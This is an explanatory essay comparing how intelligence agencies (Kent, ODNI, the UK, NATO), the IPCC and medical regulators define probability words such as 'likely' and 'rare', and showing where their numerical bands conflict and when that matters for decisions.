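# Conflicting probability words across institutions, and which scale AI systems should use

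## Probability words and why institutions define them

Probability words are words and phrases that express how probable something is, such as "likely", "unlikely", "almost certain" and "remote chance". They appear in everyday speech and in intelligence reports, climate assessments and medicine leaflets, but readers attach different numbers to them. Suppose two managers at one company read the security warning "an attack is likely", and one takes it to mean a 60% chance and the other 80%. Shutting down the company's network for a week would cost $700,000, and an attack on the running network would cost $1 million, so a shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 70%. The first manager would therefore keep the network running, and the second would shut it down.

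Something similar happened before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, when US-backed Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but in writing told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Gray later believed that the vague wording had enabled a strategic blunder, though nobody can know what Kennedy would have done with the figure.

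To prevent such misunderstandings, an institution can publish a verbal scale, an ordered set of probability words with a numerical range, or band, for each. For example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the band for "likely" at 55 to 80% in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015). These words express likelihood, meaning how probable the writer judges an event or claim to be. Many institutions add a confidence rating, a separate judgement of how good the supporting evidence is.

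Bands also make it possible to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. Of 100 claims that a well-calibrated forecaster makes at 70%, about 70 should prove true. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so a count of 66 or 75 is unremarkable, while 50 would mean that the forecaster was overconfident and 90 that the forecaster was too cautious. Good calibration does not require much insight, since someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but those answers don't help anyone tell which ones are. Calibration can't be checked without a number or a band. If 95 of 100 events that an analyst called "likely" happened, the word was too weak under the US band. If the analyst had instead written that each event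 "may well" happen, almost no count would have shown the wording to be wrong.

### Chance, share and evidence

A percentage has to be a percentage of something, and one probability word can express several different things. "Rain is likely tomorrow" gives the chance of a single event. "Headaches are likely with this drug" usually describes the share of patients who get them. "That building is likely a barracks" may describe how strong the evidence is.

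Chance and share are easy to confuse because people often use a share to estimate a chance. If 20% of patients get a headache, then 20% is a sensible estimate for a patient the doctor knows nothing else about, but a poor one for a patient with a history of migraine. The chance also differs from the share when the event concerns a group. In a ward of ten patients who each have a 20% chance of a headache, the chance that at least one gets a headache is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if the cases are independent. A nurse can therefore accurately say that a headache on the ward is very likely, while a doctor accurately says that each patient will probably not have one. Words of quantity such as "few" and "several" are also vague. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a 1964 survey of US intelligence analysts and policy officers, treated these words separately from words for odds and found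 little agreement on what the quantity words meant.

Strength of evidence is distinct from likelihood. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin, which most people would say, with high confidence, has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a 50% chance to a coup in a country that few outsiders can visit, but have almost nothing to base the figure on. New information could easily change the estimate for the coup but should hardly change the one for the coin.

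Official writers have confused probability with confidence in important documents. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election. It included a table of fourteen probability words in seven bands, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader cannot tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or only thought the evidence was weaker.

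ODNI tells analysts to base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and forbids them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 version of its directive required confidence levels but didn't define them. Analysts and agencies set the boundaries between levels inconsistently as a result, according to the National Intelligence University, a US government college. British analysts use one framework for probability and another for confidence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says the two cover different but related aspects of uncertainty.

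### Sherman Kent's proposal

The idea of giving probability words fixed meanings in intelligence work goes back to Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates. He described it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), a confidential essay in the agency's own journal. The story begins in March 1951, when the office issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgement was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

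A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65-35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of the board that had agreed the text. Their odds ranged from 20-80 to 80-20, so people who had worked on the same sentence for some time and all approved it disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not. This disturbed Kent more than the failure to communicate with the State Department. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and the board might have agreed only on the wording of all the earlier ones. The phrase was no clearer thirteen years later, when only about half of the analysts in Wark's survey came within ten points of the most common answer.

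Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, first drew up a list of eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They gave this up because the data could not support such fine distinctions and readers would not notice them in the wording. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five grades between certainty and impossibility. The ranges in the right-hand column below are calculated from Kent's margins.

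| Kent's words | Kent's figure | Implied range |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |
| Impossibility | 0% | 0% |

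The scale has no word for probabilities from 12 to 20%, or for the few points between 60 and 63%. Kent also didn't keep strictly to the table, which groups "unlikely" with "probably not" at 30%, while a note to readers equates "unlikely" with a chance of about one in four. He also saw a problem that numbers could not solve. A 30% chance of something grave deserves attention, but an analyst who follows the table and calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

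Kent deliberately left the word "possible" off the scale. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and to which they could assign no odds. They were never to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility", "just possible" and "distinct possibility". He did accept synonyms for the graded words, such as "likely" and "we believe" for "probable", but combining them caused a problem. If each means 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. No writer intends that, so Kent ruled that "likely" should express the odds and "we believe" should not change them.

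Some of Kent's colleagues resisted defining probability words. Kent, who counted himself among the "mathematicians", somewhat disapprovingly called them the "poets". The poets held that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases like "may well" to hint at odds when the evidence could not support "probably". Kent considered this fudging, but he granted that many readers are poets too, and that a carefully graded word is wasted on someone who reads for the general drift. His reply mostly expressed his displeasure: "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The objection is empirical, and later surveys of how people read probability words bear on it more than anything either side could offer in 1964.

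The mathematicians had also disagreed among themselves, so rival scales were in use inside one country's intelligence services before any of them had an official one. One intelligence project used "firm" for units whose existence was 90 to 95% certain, where Kent would have written "almost certain", and as a result its other words didn't match the table either. Photo-interpreters defined their words by the strength of the evidence. They called a building's function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the other functions they had considered, and "probable" when the evidence was strong and the alternatives looked quite doubtful. Kent thought their "possible" matched the table's "probable", and their "probable" matched its "almost certain".

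### Why institutions kept words

CIA editors wrote in their introduction to a later reprint of Kent's essay that the effort "did not prevail". That was true at the CIA, but at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), General Daniel Graham had the table printed inside the cover of the agency's estimates. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes Kent's recollection of this.

Marchio describes how the DIA then tried numbers. From January 1976, its analysts put percentages on judgements in some reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, and few liked the letters. With a response rate of 17%, the survey is weak evidence of what the other readers thought, but the agency dropped the letters and from July put percentages on all major judgements in one of its main report series.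 The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably about two years more in some form.

It faded for several reasons, and Marchio gives most weight to the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. Demand was also weak. Interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, published in April 1977, found little dissatisfaction with words like "probably", even though people admitted that these words did not mean the same to everyone. Some analysts had too little training to produce good percentages. The agency also did not consistently track whether its judgements came true, so it could not show that events its analysts gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

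The most common objection to numerical probabilities is false precision. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, said in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The UK government similarly says that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could make them look too exact. This objection has some merit, but it applies only to single figures. "Between 55 and 80%" is exactly as imprecise as a word defined as 55 to 80%, and readers need no glossary to understand it. There is also evidence that finer distinctions can be useful. When Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to the coarser steps that official words allow, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The forecasters were tournament volunteers answering well-defined questions, which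 is easier than much of what intelligence analysts have to judge, but the result still counts against the view that distinctions finer than a seven-word scale are meaningless.

Other reasons for using words instead of numbers have less to do with accuracy. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, cites a study of Canadian analysts who found numbers hard to work out and worried that managers would use them to score performance. People also find words easier and more natural. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a review by Dhami and Mandel (2022), reports that most people prefer to give probabilities in words and receive them in numbers. Institutions consist largely of people who give them, so this preference favors words. The review also reports that vague words help a forecaster keep credibility after a mistake.

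Institutions adopted probability words with official number ranges as a compromise between words and numbers, but for different reasons. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that intelligence organisations wrote rules for communicating probability after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which rested on wrong intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Nearly all of them chose standard words with number ranges. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needed consistency across its reports, which come from three working groups with many authors in different sciences. Its guidance note (IPCC, 2010) gives them a common language for uncertainty.

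### Many vocabularies, one AI system

A verbal scale works best within a closed group. ODNI can require its analysts to take training on it every year, and an agency can print the table in the report itself. Even so, a former US analyst recalled in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official framework.

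A general-purpose AI system may answer a pharmacist, a climate researcher and a defence analyst within the same minute, and each may have learned "likely" or "common" from a different table. The documents they ask it to summarise may use still other scales, since food safety bodies also have their own, as Dhami and Mandel note. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief gave ChatGPT a home-made scale with four bands and asked how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was. It answered "Possible (30–50%)". Kent would have allowed "possible" only where no odds could be given, and the photo-interpreters of 1964 would have taken it to mean that a deal was more likely than any other outcome they had considered. When a user supplies no scale, the system has to choose among such meanings itself.

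## The US, UK, NATO and IPCC scales compared

"Likely" has several official meanings. Four of the best known come from the US intelligence agencies, their British counterparts, NATO and the IPCC. The table lists their words from most to least probable, with bands in percent and synonyms after a slash. The "≈" signs come from the UK government's scale.

| US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / nearly certain: 95–99 | Almost certain: ≈95 to <100 | – | Virtually certain: 99–100 |
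| Very likely / highly probable: 80–95 | Highly likely: ≈80 to ≈90 | Highly likely: >90 | Very likely: 90–100 |
| Likely / probable: 55–80 | Likely / probable: ≈55 to ≈75 | Likely: 60–90 | Likely: 66–100 |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds: 45–55 | Realistic possibility: ≈40 to <50 | Even chance: 40–60 | About as likely as not: 33–66 |
| Unlikely / improbable: 20–45 | Unlikely: ≈25 to ≈35 | Unlikely: 10–40 | Unlikely: 0–33 |
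| Very unlikely / highly improbable: 5–20 | Highly unlikely: ≈10 to ≈20 | Highly unlikely: <10 | Very unlikely: 0–10 |
| Almost no chance / remote: 1–5 | Remote chance: >0 to ≈5 | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1 |

Words in the same row have a similar rank, but rank is a poor guide to the probabilities they stand for. For instance, NATO and the UK both use "highly likely", but NATO's range begins where the UK's ends.

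### Which versions are current

The US probability table has not changed since ODNI issued it in January 2015 as part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). ODNI has since amended the directive to require yearly training and to make the official who hears analysts' complaints more independent.

The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is older. The Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch developed it in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK government now use an updated form, according to Defence Intelligence (2023). The bands in the table come from guidance the UK government published in March 2025. They are named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

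NATO's five bands are the hardest to check. They are public in a ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, a manual for the staff who supply intelligence to commanders, but they may be out of date. The June 2016 edition of the manual is no longer active, and NATO has restricted access to the November 2021 and May 2022 versions.

The IPCC wrote its guidance note in 2010 for its fifth assessment report and kept it for the sixth. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports published after the fifth assessment, notes that the framework stayed the same despite criticism that IPCC authors had applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

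The seventh assessment, now under way, apparently uses the same 2010 note. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop cites the note as the basis for rating findings, although the workshop's steering committee wrote this material and the panel did not formally endorse it. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), from the same month, describe the meetings, drafts and recruitment of the working group on physical science and mention no new guidance on uncertainty. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, January 2026) also builds on the existing framework. Its co-authors include Michael Mastrandrea, who is listed first on the 2010 note.

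The IPCC could still revise its scale. The February workshop was meant to recommend ways of strengthening the panel's methods, including how it assesses uncertainty, and its general procedures are due for review. But outside experts were due to review the physical science group's first draft from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026), so the draft's authors would now receive a new scale in the middle of their work.

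### How each institution divides the range

ODNI's seven bands cover every probability from 1 to 99%, whereas Kent's scale left gaps. The bands are also symmetric around 50%. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, which is "likely", it has a 30% chance of not happening, which is "unlikely".

The bands are narrowest at the ends. "Likely" is 25 points wide and "almost certain" only 4. This makes sense because a few points matter more near certainty. Raising a forecast from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%, while raising it from 60% to 64% cuts that chance by only a tenth. Neighbouring bands share end points, so a chance of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", but few estimates are precise enough for this to matter.

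Each US band has two names, and ODNI strongly encourages analysts to take all their words from one set. If a report calls one event "likely" and another "probable", readers might infer a difference the analyst didn't intend. A report that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The UK scale also has seven grades but leaves six gaps of about five points each between them, such as the one from 75 to 80%. In total, about 30 of the 100 points have no word. Defence Intelligence explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The gaps cause little trouble for analysts who think in steps of five points, because every step from 5 to 95% except 50% has a word. An analyst with a finer estimate, such as 77%, has to round it to 75% ("likely") or 80% ("highly likely").

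The missing word at 50% is more of a problem, since a British analyst who puts a candidate's chances at 50% has no official term for it. In its *Common Analytical Standards*, PHIA (2025) asks analysts to state and explain the meaning of any probability language from outside the Yardstick, so an analyst could write "an even chance" and add that this means 50%. PHIA also wants each judgement to include a timeframe. The bands mean little without one, since a coup that is "unlikely" this month may be "likely" within ten years.

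The British scale is not symmetrical. "Realistic possibility" covers about 40 to 50%, but the matching range above the middle, 50 to 60%, is partly a gap and partly "likely". If a government had a 42% chance of falling, a British report could accurately call its fall "a realistic possibility" and its survival "likely". Readers may form different impressions depending on which description they see. The IPCC warns its authors about this kind of framing and suggests they consider reporting both sides, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving. The asymmetry also lets writers avoid some of the gaps by turning a sentence round. For example, the British scale has no word for a 37% chance, but the 63% chance that the event will not happen is "likely".

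NATO's scale has only five grades. Staff can learn it quickly, which may suit an alliance whose officers come from many countries. But the scale is coarse enough that "likely" describes both a 61% and an 89% chance, although the chance that the event won't happen is more than three times as high in the first case (39%) as in the second (11%).

NATO's manual also contains a second set of probability words, with no percentages attached. Before analysts assess future events, they grade information with a letter for the reliability of the source and a digit for the credibility of the content. B2, for example, means that the source is usually reliable and the content is "probably true". A 3 means "possibly true" and a 5 means "improbable". The two tables don't link "probably true" to the 60 to 90% band for "likely", but an AI system that summarises NATO material could easily treat them as one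 scale.

The IPCC nests its probability bands, so anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely", and anything "very likely" is also "likely". Each of these terms sets a minimum probability, while the terms on the unlikely side set a maximum. Among the main terms, only "about as likely as not" has both a minimum above 0% and a maximum below 100%.

The IPCC's nested bands suit rough estimates. Suppose climate models put the chance of some outcome between 70 and 95%. On the US scale, this range spans "likely" and "very likely", so neither word is clearly right. An IPCC author can write "likely", because the whole range lies above 66%.

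A nested word is also harder to prove wrong. If 95 out of 100 events called "likely" happen, a US analyst's "likely" was too weak, but the record still fits the IPCC's definition. The IPCC partly makes up for this by telling authors to choose the language that "conveys the most information to the reader". An author who follows this advice will write "very likely" when the evidence supports at least 90%, so a careful reader can usually take "likely" to mean 66 to 90%. The definition doesn't guarantee this, since the author may have had a range like the 70 to 95% above.

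Three optional terms make the scale finer: "extremely likely" (95 to 100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%), and "extremely unlikely" (0 to 5%). A 58% chance is therefore both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not", which a newcomer could easily take for a contradiction.

The IPCC can also apply these words to a range of values. If a report called a sea level rise of 40 to 60 centimetres "likely", the chance of a rise outside that range could still be as high as one in three. An engineer who treated 60 centimetres as the worst case would seriously underestimate the risk.

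The UK government prefers words to percentages, but the IPCC prefers that its authors give a probability range, such as 90 to 95%, or a full distribution instead of words when they know enough to do so. It also describes the boundaries between its bands as "fuzzy", so 65% and 67% are not meaningfully different even though a boundary lies between them.

### How each institution handles confidence

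All four institutions separate likelihood from confidence, but they define confidence differently and have different rules for combining the two.

ODNI has the strictest rule on wording. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely." The analyst could instead write, "An attack is unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this assessment because it rests mainly on one source." ODNI says the rule is meant to avoid confusion. A hurried reader of the first version might remember "high" and "attack" and forget "unlikely". The rule covers only sentence wording, and the current directive, like the 2007 version, does not define the confidence levels.

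British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low using an evaluation tool that covers the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They add a statement explaining what remains uncertain, how this affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what could raise their confidence. The UK government regards confidence partly as a measure of stability, so the rating helps readers see how easily a judgement could change.

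NATO has the same three levels but defines them by the evidence alone. High confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection, and a clear judgement must be possible. Moderate confidence applies when the evidence is open to several interpretations, or is plausible but lacks corroboration. Low confidence applies when the information is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources. NATO staff could therefore give a well-sourced assessment of a fast-moving battle a "high" rating, while British analysts would rate it lower because of the volatility. The passage that introduces NATO's two tables uses the phrase "confidence and/or probability levels" and does not forbid putting both in one sentence.

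The IPCC's procedure has more steps. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give either a level of confidence or a likelihood. If only one of these is true, they do so when possible and otherwise report the two ratings, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the ratings. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and the IPCC tells authors to use the bottom two only for areas of major concern.

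IPCC authors often give a confidence level instead of a likelihood, whereas US analysts normally use confidence to describe the basis for a likelihood. When IPCC authors write that a trend will continue and add "high confidence", they are rating the finding itself. The phrase therefore looks like a high probability that the finding is true, but the IPCC explicitly tells readers not to interpret it that way. Such phrases are common, and *Confident, likely, or both* found that the growing use of confidence terms in earlier IPCC reports had continued in the special reports.

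A missing confidence rating also means different things in different institutions. The IPCC lets authors leave out the confidence level beside a likelihood if it is "high" or "very high". A "likely" with no confidence level therefore implies strong evidence in an IPCC report, while in a NATO report it may only mean that the writer gave no rating. If someone copies both judgements into one briefing, the reader cannot see the difference.

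There is also some doubt about whether an AI system should use the IPCC's terms for its own estimates. Steering committee members argue in the IPCC workshop material that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, because this requires human judgement about the quality of evidence and expert knowledge that may not yet be published. This is their opinion, not a test result. But the IPCC's "very likely" normally stands for the agreed view of a team that has reviewed the evidence. If an AI system used the term for a quick estimate of 92%, the estimate would fall within the IPCC's probability range for the term, but the system would not have followed the IPCC's procedure.

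### Where the words disagree

The next table shows the word each institution would use for the same chance. For the IPCC, it lists the narrowest of the seven main terms that fits.

| Chance | US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
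| 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Even chance | About as likely as not |
| 58% | Likely | Likely | Even chance | About as likely as not |
| 70% | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Highly likely | Very likely |

An 85% chance is "very likely" on the US scale and "highly likely" on the UK scale, but only "likely" on the NATO and IPCC scales. The scales disagree more at 42%, because their four terms do not all suggest the same attitude to the risk. The US term, "unlikely", sounds like a reason to focus on other risks, while the UK term, "a realistic possibility", sounds like a reason to prepare.

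The four scales overlap on "likely" only between 66 and 75%. The IPCC sets the lower limit because its range for the word starts highest, and the UK sets the upper limit because its range ends lowest. The scales overlap on "unlikely" only between 25 and 33%, where the UK sets the lower limit and the IPCC the upper one. These overlaps total 17 percentage points, and the four scales share no word for any other probability.

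Most of the disagreement remains when the IPCC scale is left out. The US, UK and NATO intelligence scales agree only on "likely" from 60 to 75% and "unlikely" from 25 to 35%, a total of 25 percentage points. The US and the UK are both NATO members, so an officer from either country may have to use the national scale in one report and NATO's in the next.

If readers don't know which scale a writer used, "likely" could mean anything from 55 to 100%, and "unlikely" anything from 0 to 45%. They can tell little more than whether the writer meant a probability above or below 50%.

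Much of the disagreement comes from words like "very" and "highly". For likely events, the US and the UK start using them at 80%, and NATO and the IPCC at 90%. For unlikely events, the US and the UK use them at 20% and below, and NATO and the IPCC at 10% and below. The US and IPCC ranges for "very likely" therefore overlap only between 90 and 95%, and their ranges for "very unlikely" only between 5 and 10%.

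The conflict is worse for "highly likely" and "highly unlikely". The British bands are about 80 to 90% and about 10 to 20%, while NATO's are above 90% and below 10%. No probability fits both definitions, except at the approximate edges of the British bands. A writer addressing both audiences has to avoid these phrases or explain them.

### Which conflicts can change a decision

A conflict between scales does damage when the number the writer meant and the number the reader understood fall on opposite sides of the point at which the reader would act, as with the two managers and the network shutdown. For a precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, that point is C/L. If the writer's number, p, is correct, a reader who makes the wrong choice loses, on average, L times the distance between p and C/L. This is at most L times the distance between the two numbers, so a misunderstanding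 of one or two percentage points does little harm unless L is enormous.

By this test, several of the differences are harmless. The US and British bands for "almost certain" are practically the same, and "very likely" in a US report means practically the same as "highly likely" in a British one, except near 95%. NATO's overlap at exactly 60%, which is both "likely" and "an even chance", does not matter. The four institutions' different words for 85% do not matter either, as long as each reader has the right table and needs only a rough idea of the chance.

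The two meanings of "highly unlikely" can lead to expensive mistakes. Suppose a British analyst uses the phrase for a 15% chance of an attack on a supply route, and a NATO logistics officer takes it to mean less than 10%. A safer route would cost an extra $100,000, and an attack would cost $1 million, so the safer route is worth taking if the chance of an attack is above 10%. The officer keeps to the usual route, where the expected loss is $150,000, so the misunderstanding costs $50,000 on average. A NATO analyst who used the same phrase for a 3% chance could lead a British reader to make the opposite mistake and spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $30,000.

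"Highly likely" can mislead in the same way. A commander who acts only when the chance is above 90% might act on a British report whose author meant 82%.

The conflict over plain "likely" is smaller but probably comes up more often, because the word is so common. A US analyst may use it for a 57% chance, and a reader who knows only the IPCC scale will assume at least 66%. That reader could then wrongly take a precaution that is justified only above, say, 60%. A reader who knows only the US scale will assume that an IPCC "likely" means at most 80%, when it may mean 88%. A US analyst can also call a 44% chance "unlikely", which a reader using the IPCC scale would take to mean 33% or less.

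Even a reader who knows the right scale may find its bands too wide for the decision at hand. In the 42% example, suppose one reader would act if the chance were above 30% and another only if it were above 50%. Both can decide from the British phrase "realistic possibility", which means about 40 to 50%. With the US "unlikely", which covers 20 to 45%, the second reader knows not to act, but the first is unsure. With NATO's "even chance" or the IPCC's "about as likely as not", the first reader knows to act, but the second is unsure. At 85%, a reader who would act above 75% can decide from the US and British terms, but not from "likely", the term NATO and the IPCC use.

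Wide probability bands matter most at the bottom of the scales, where a small difference in probability can mean a large difference in expected loss. NATO's "highly unlikely" covers both a 9% and a 0.1% chance. For an accident that would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $90 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. The lowest US band stops at 1%, so analysts have no official word for a chance of one in a thousand, and a reader who sees "remote" may assume a risk at least ten times as high. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%, but no word on any of the four scales separates one chance in 200 from one in a million. The IPCC encourages its authors to give figures for such outcomes when they can, because improbable events can have very large effects.

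## Probability words in medicine

Drug regulators have to distinguish between much smaller chances than the intelligence scales allow, because millions of people may take the same drug. European regulators therefore have their own verbal scale for side effects, in which four of the five words mean chances below 10%. Other medical documents use probability words in ways unrelated to this scale. "Probably" can refer to the strength of the evidence in a research review and to a chance of at least 98% in a breast-scan report.

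### The European side-effect bands

The ranges in the table come from a 2009 European Commission guideline on the product information that drug companies write for doctors. The last column gives the wording that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends for the leaflet in the medicine's box.

| Word | Share of patients | Leaflet wording |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | may affect more than 1 in 10 people |
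| Common | 1% to just under 10% | may affect up to 1 in 10 people |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | may affect up to 1 in 100 people |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | below 0.01% | may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |

*Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, a page by the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, traces the bands to a working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences. Companies list the most frequent reactions first within each organ system, and every official EU language has fixed terms for the headings, so doctors can quickly compare two drugs. The Commission also bans vague reassurances such as "adverse reactions are normally rare".

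The bands describe how many patients on the drug get the symptom, and some of them would have had it without the drug. If 6% of patients on a drug get headaches and 5% of those on a placebo do too, headache counts as "common", although the drug probably causes only about a sixth of the cases. The Commission lets companies state both rates but does not let them base the word on the difference. The period covered also varies, because a company normally uses the most representative length of treatment, which might be a week or a year. The standard leaflet wording doesn't include this period.

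Sometimes the word depends mostly on how much data the company has. Suppose doctors report a reaction that never occurred in the trials. If its true rate is p, the chance that none of n trial patients would have had it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The Commission tells companies to treat 3/n as the upper limit on the rate and to base the word on that limit. With 3,600 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,200 and the reaction is "rare". With 1,000 patients, the limit would be 3 in 1,000 and the same reaction would be "uncommon".

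The leaflet wording leaves out the lower end of each band. Read literally, "up to 1 in 10" includes a side effect that occurs in one person in a million, much as the IPCC's "likely" includes near-certainty. A patient who takes the upper limit as the actual rate will overestimate most side effects, by a factor of up to ten in the three middle bands.

### How the guidance has changed

The ranges are the same as in the Commission's 1998 guidelines, but regulators have changed how leaflets present them. The early guidance recommended the words, and a 2009 guideline on leaflets added figures. EMA now tells companies to give both as far as possible. It rules out expressions like "more than 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10" because people in user tests did not understand them well. It accepts other descriptions of frequency if user tests support them. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts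 and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports an audit of 100 leaflets in which only 66% of frequently dispensed products used the recommended format.

EMA's leaflet template dates from 1996 and had its last major revision in 2011, according to Buch's *Update of the QRD template* (2025). A draft of version 11 would shorten and reorganise the leaflet but keep the five words and their ranges. The consultation on the draft closed in August 2025 with about 800 comments from 40 stakeholders. In June 2026, EMA's template page still listed version 11 as a draft and gave instructions for following version 10.4. The EU's revised medicines law may lead to further changes, but officials expect it to apply only from 2028, according to EMA's *Meeting Summary* (2026).

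### Other medical meanings

Many guideline panels and research reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are of a finding. In their own review, Yang and colleagues based each GRADE rating on the risk of bias in the studies, the consistency, directness and precision of the results, and the risk that some results had gone unpublished. GRADE also recommends wording to match the rating. Reviewers write that a drug "reduces" strokes when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate, and "may reduce" them when it is low.

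These words express confidence in the evidence, though they look like likelihoods. If a drug cuts strokes from 3 in 100 patients to 2 in 100, a reviewer with moderate certainty would write that it "probably reduces" strokes, but only one patient in 100 avoids a stroke because of it. A patient could easily read this as meaning that the drug will probably help them. "May" can also mislead, because it signals weak evidence in GRADE but appears in every line of the leaflet wording, however good the evidence is.

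Radiologists use "probably" differently again. In the 2013 edition of BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system for breast imaging, "probably benign" means that the chance of cancer is above zero but no more than 2%. The usual next step is another scan after about six months. Above 2%, a finding counts as "suspicious" and doctors generally consider a biopsy instead. A US intelligence analyst would call something with a 98% chance of being harmless "almost certainly" harmless. Lay people put "probable" at about 70% on average, so a patient who reads "probably benign" that way will infer a 30% chance of cancer, at least 15 times the true figure.

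US health authorities call a disease "rare" if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at any one time, or less than one person in 1,650, according to a January 2026 Vanderbilt Health article on how chatbots misjudge medical risk words. A disease that affects one American in 50,000 is therefore "rare", while a side effect with that frequency is "very rare" in Europe.

### How patients read the European words

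Patients who read medicine leaflets look at the side effects section more often than any other, according to *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients* (Knapp, Raynor and colleagues, 2009). To find out how people interpret probability words, researchers usually give them short texts that differ only in whether the chance of a side effect is given as a word or a number.

One such experiment, at cardiac rehabilitation clinics in Leeds, England, involved 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Half read about constipation, with its risk described as either "common" or 2.5%. The other half read about pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, with its risk described as either "rare" or 0.04%. Patients who read "common" estimated the chance of constipation at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the figure. For pancreatitis, the average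 estimates were 18.0% among patients who read "rare" and 2.1% among those who saw the figure.

Even the patients who saw figures overestimated the risk on average, so the words caused only part of the error. Averages also exaggerate how far off a typical patient was. If 95 people out of 100 answered 0.04% and five answered 40%, the average would be about 2%. But this exaggeration can't explain the difference between the groups, since both answered the same question about the same side effect.

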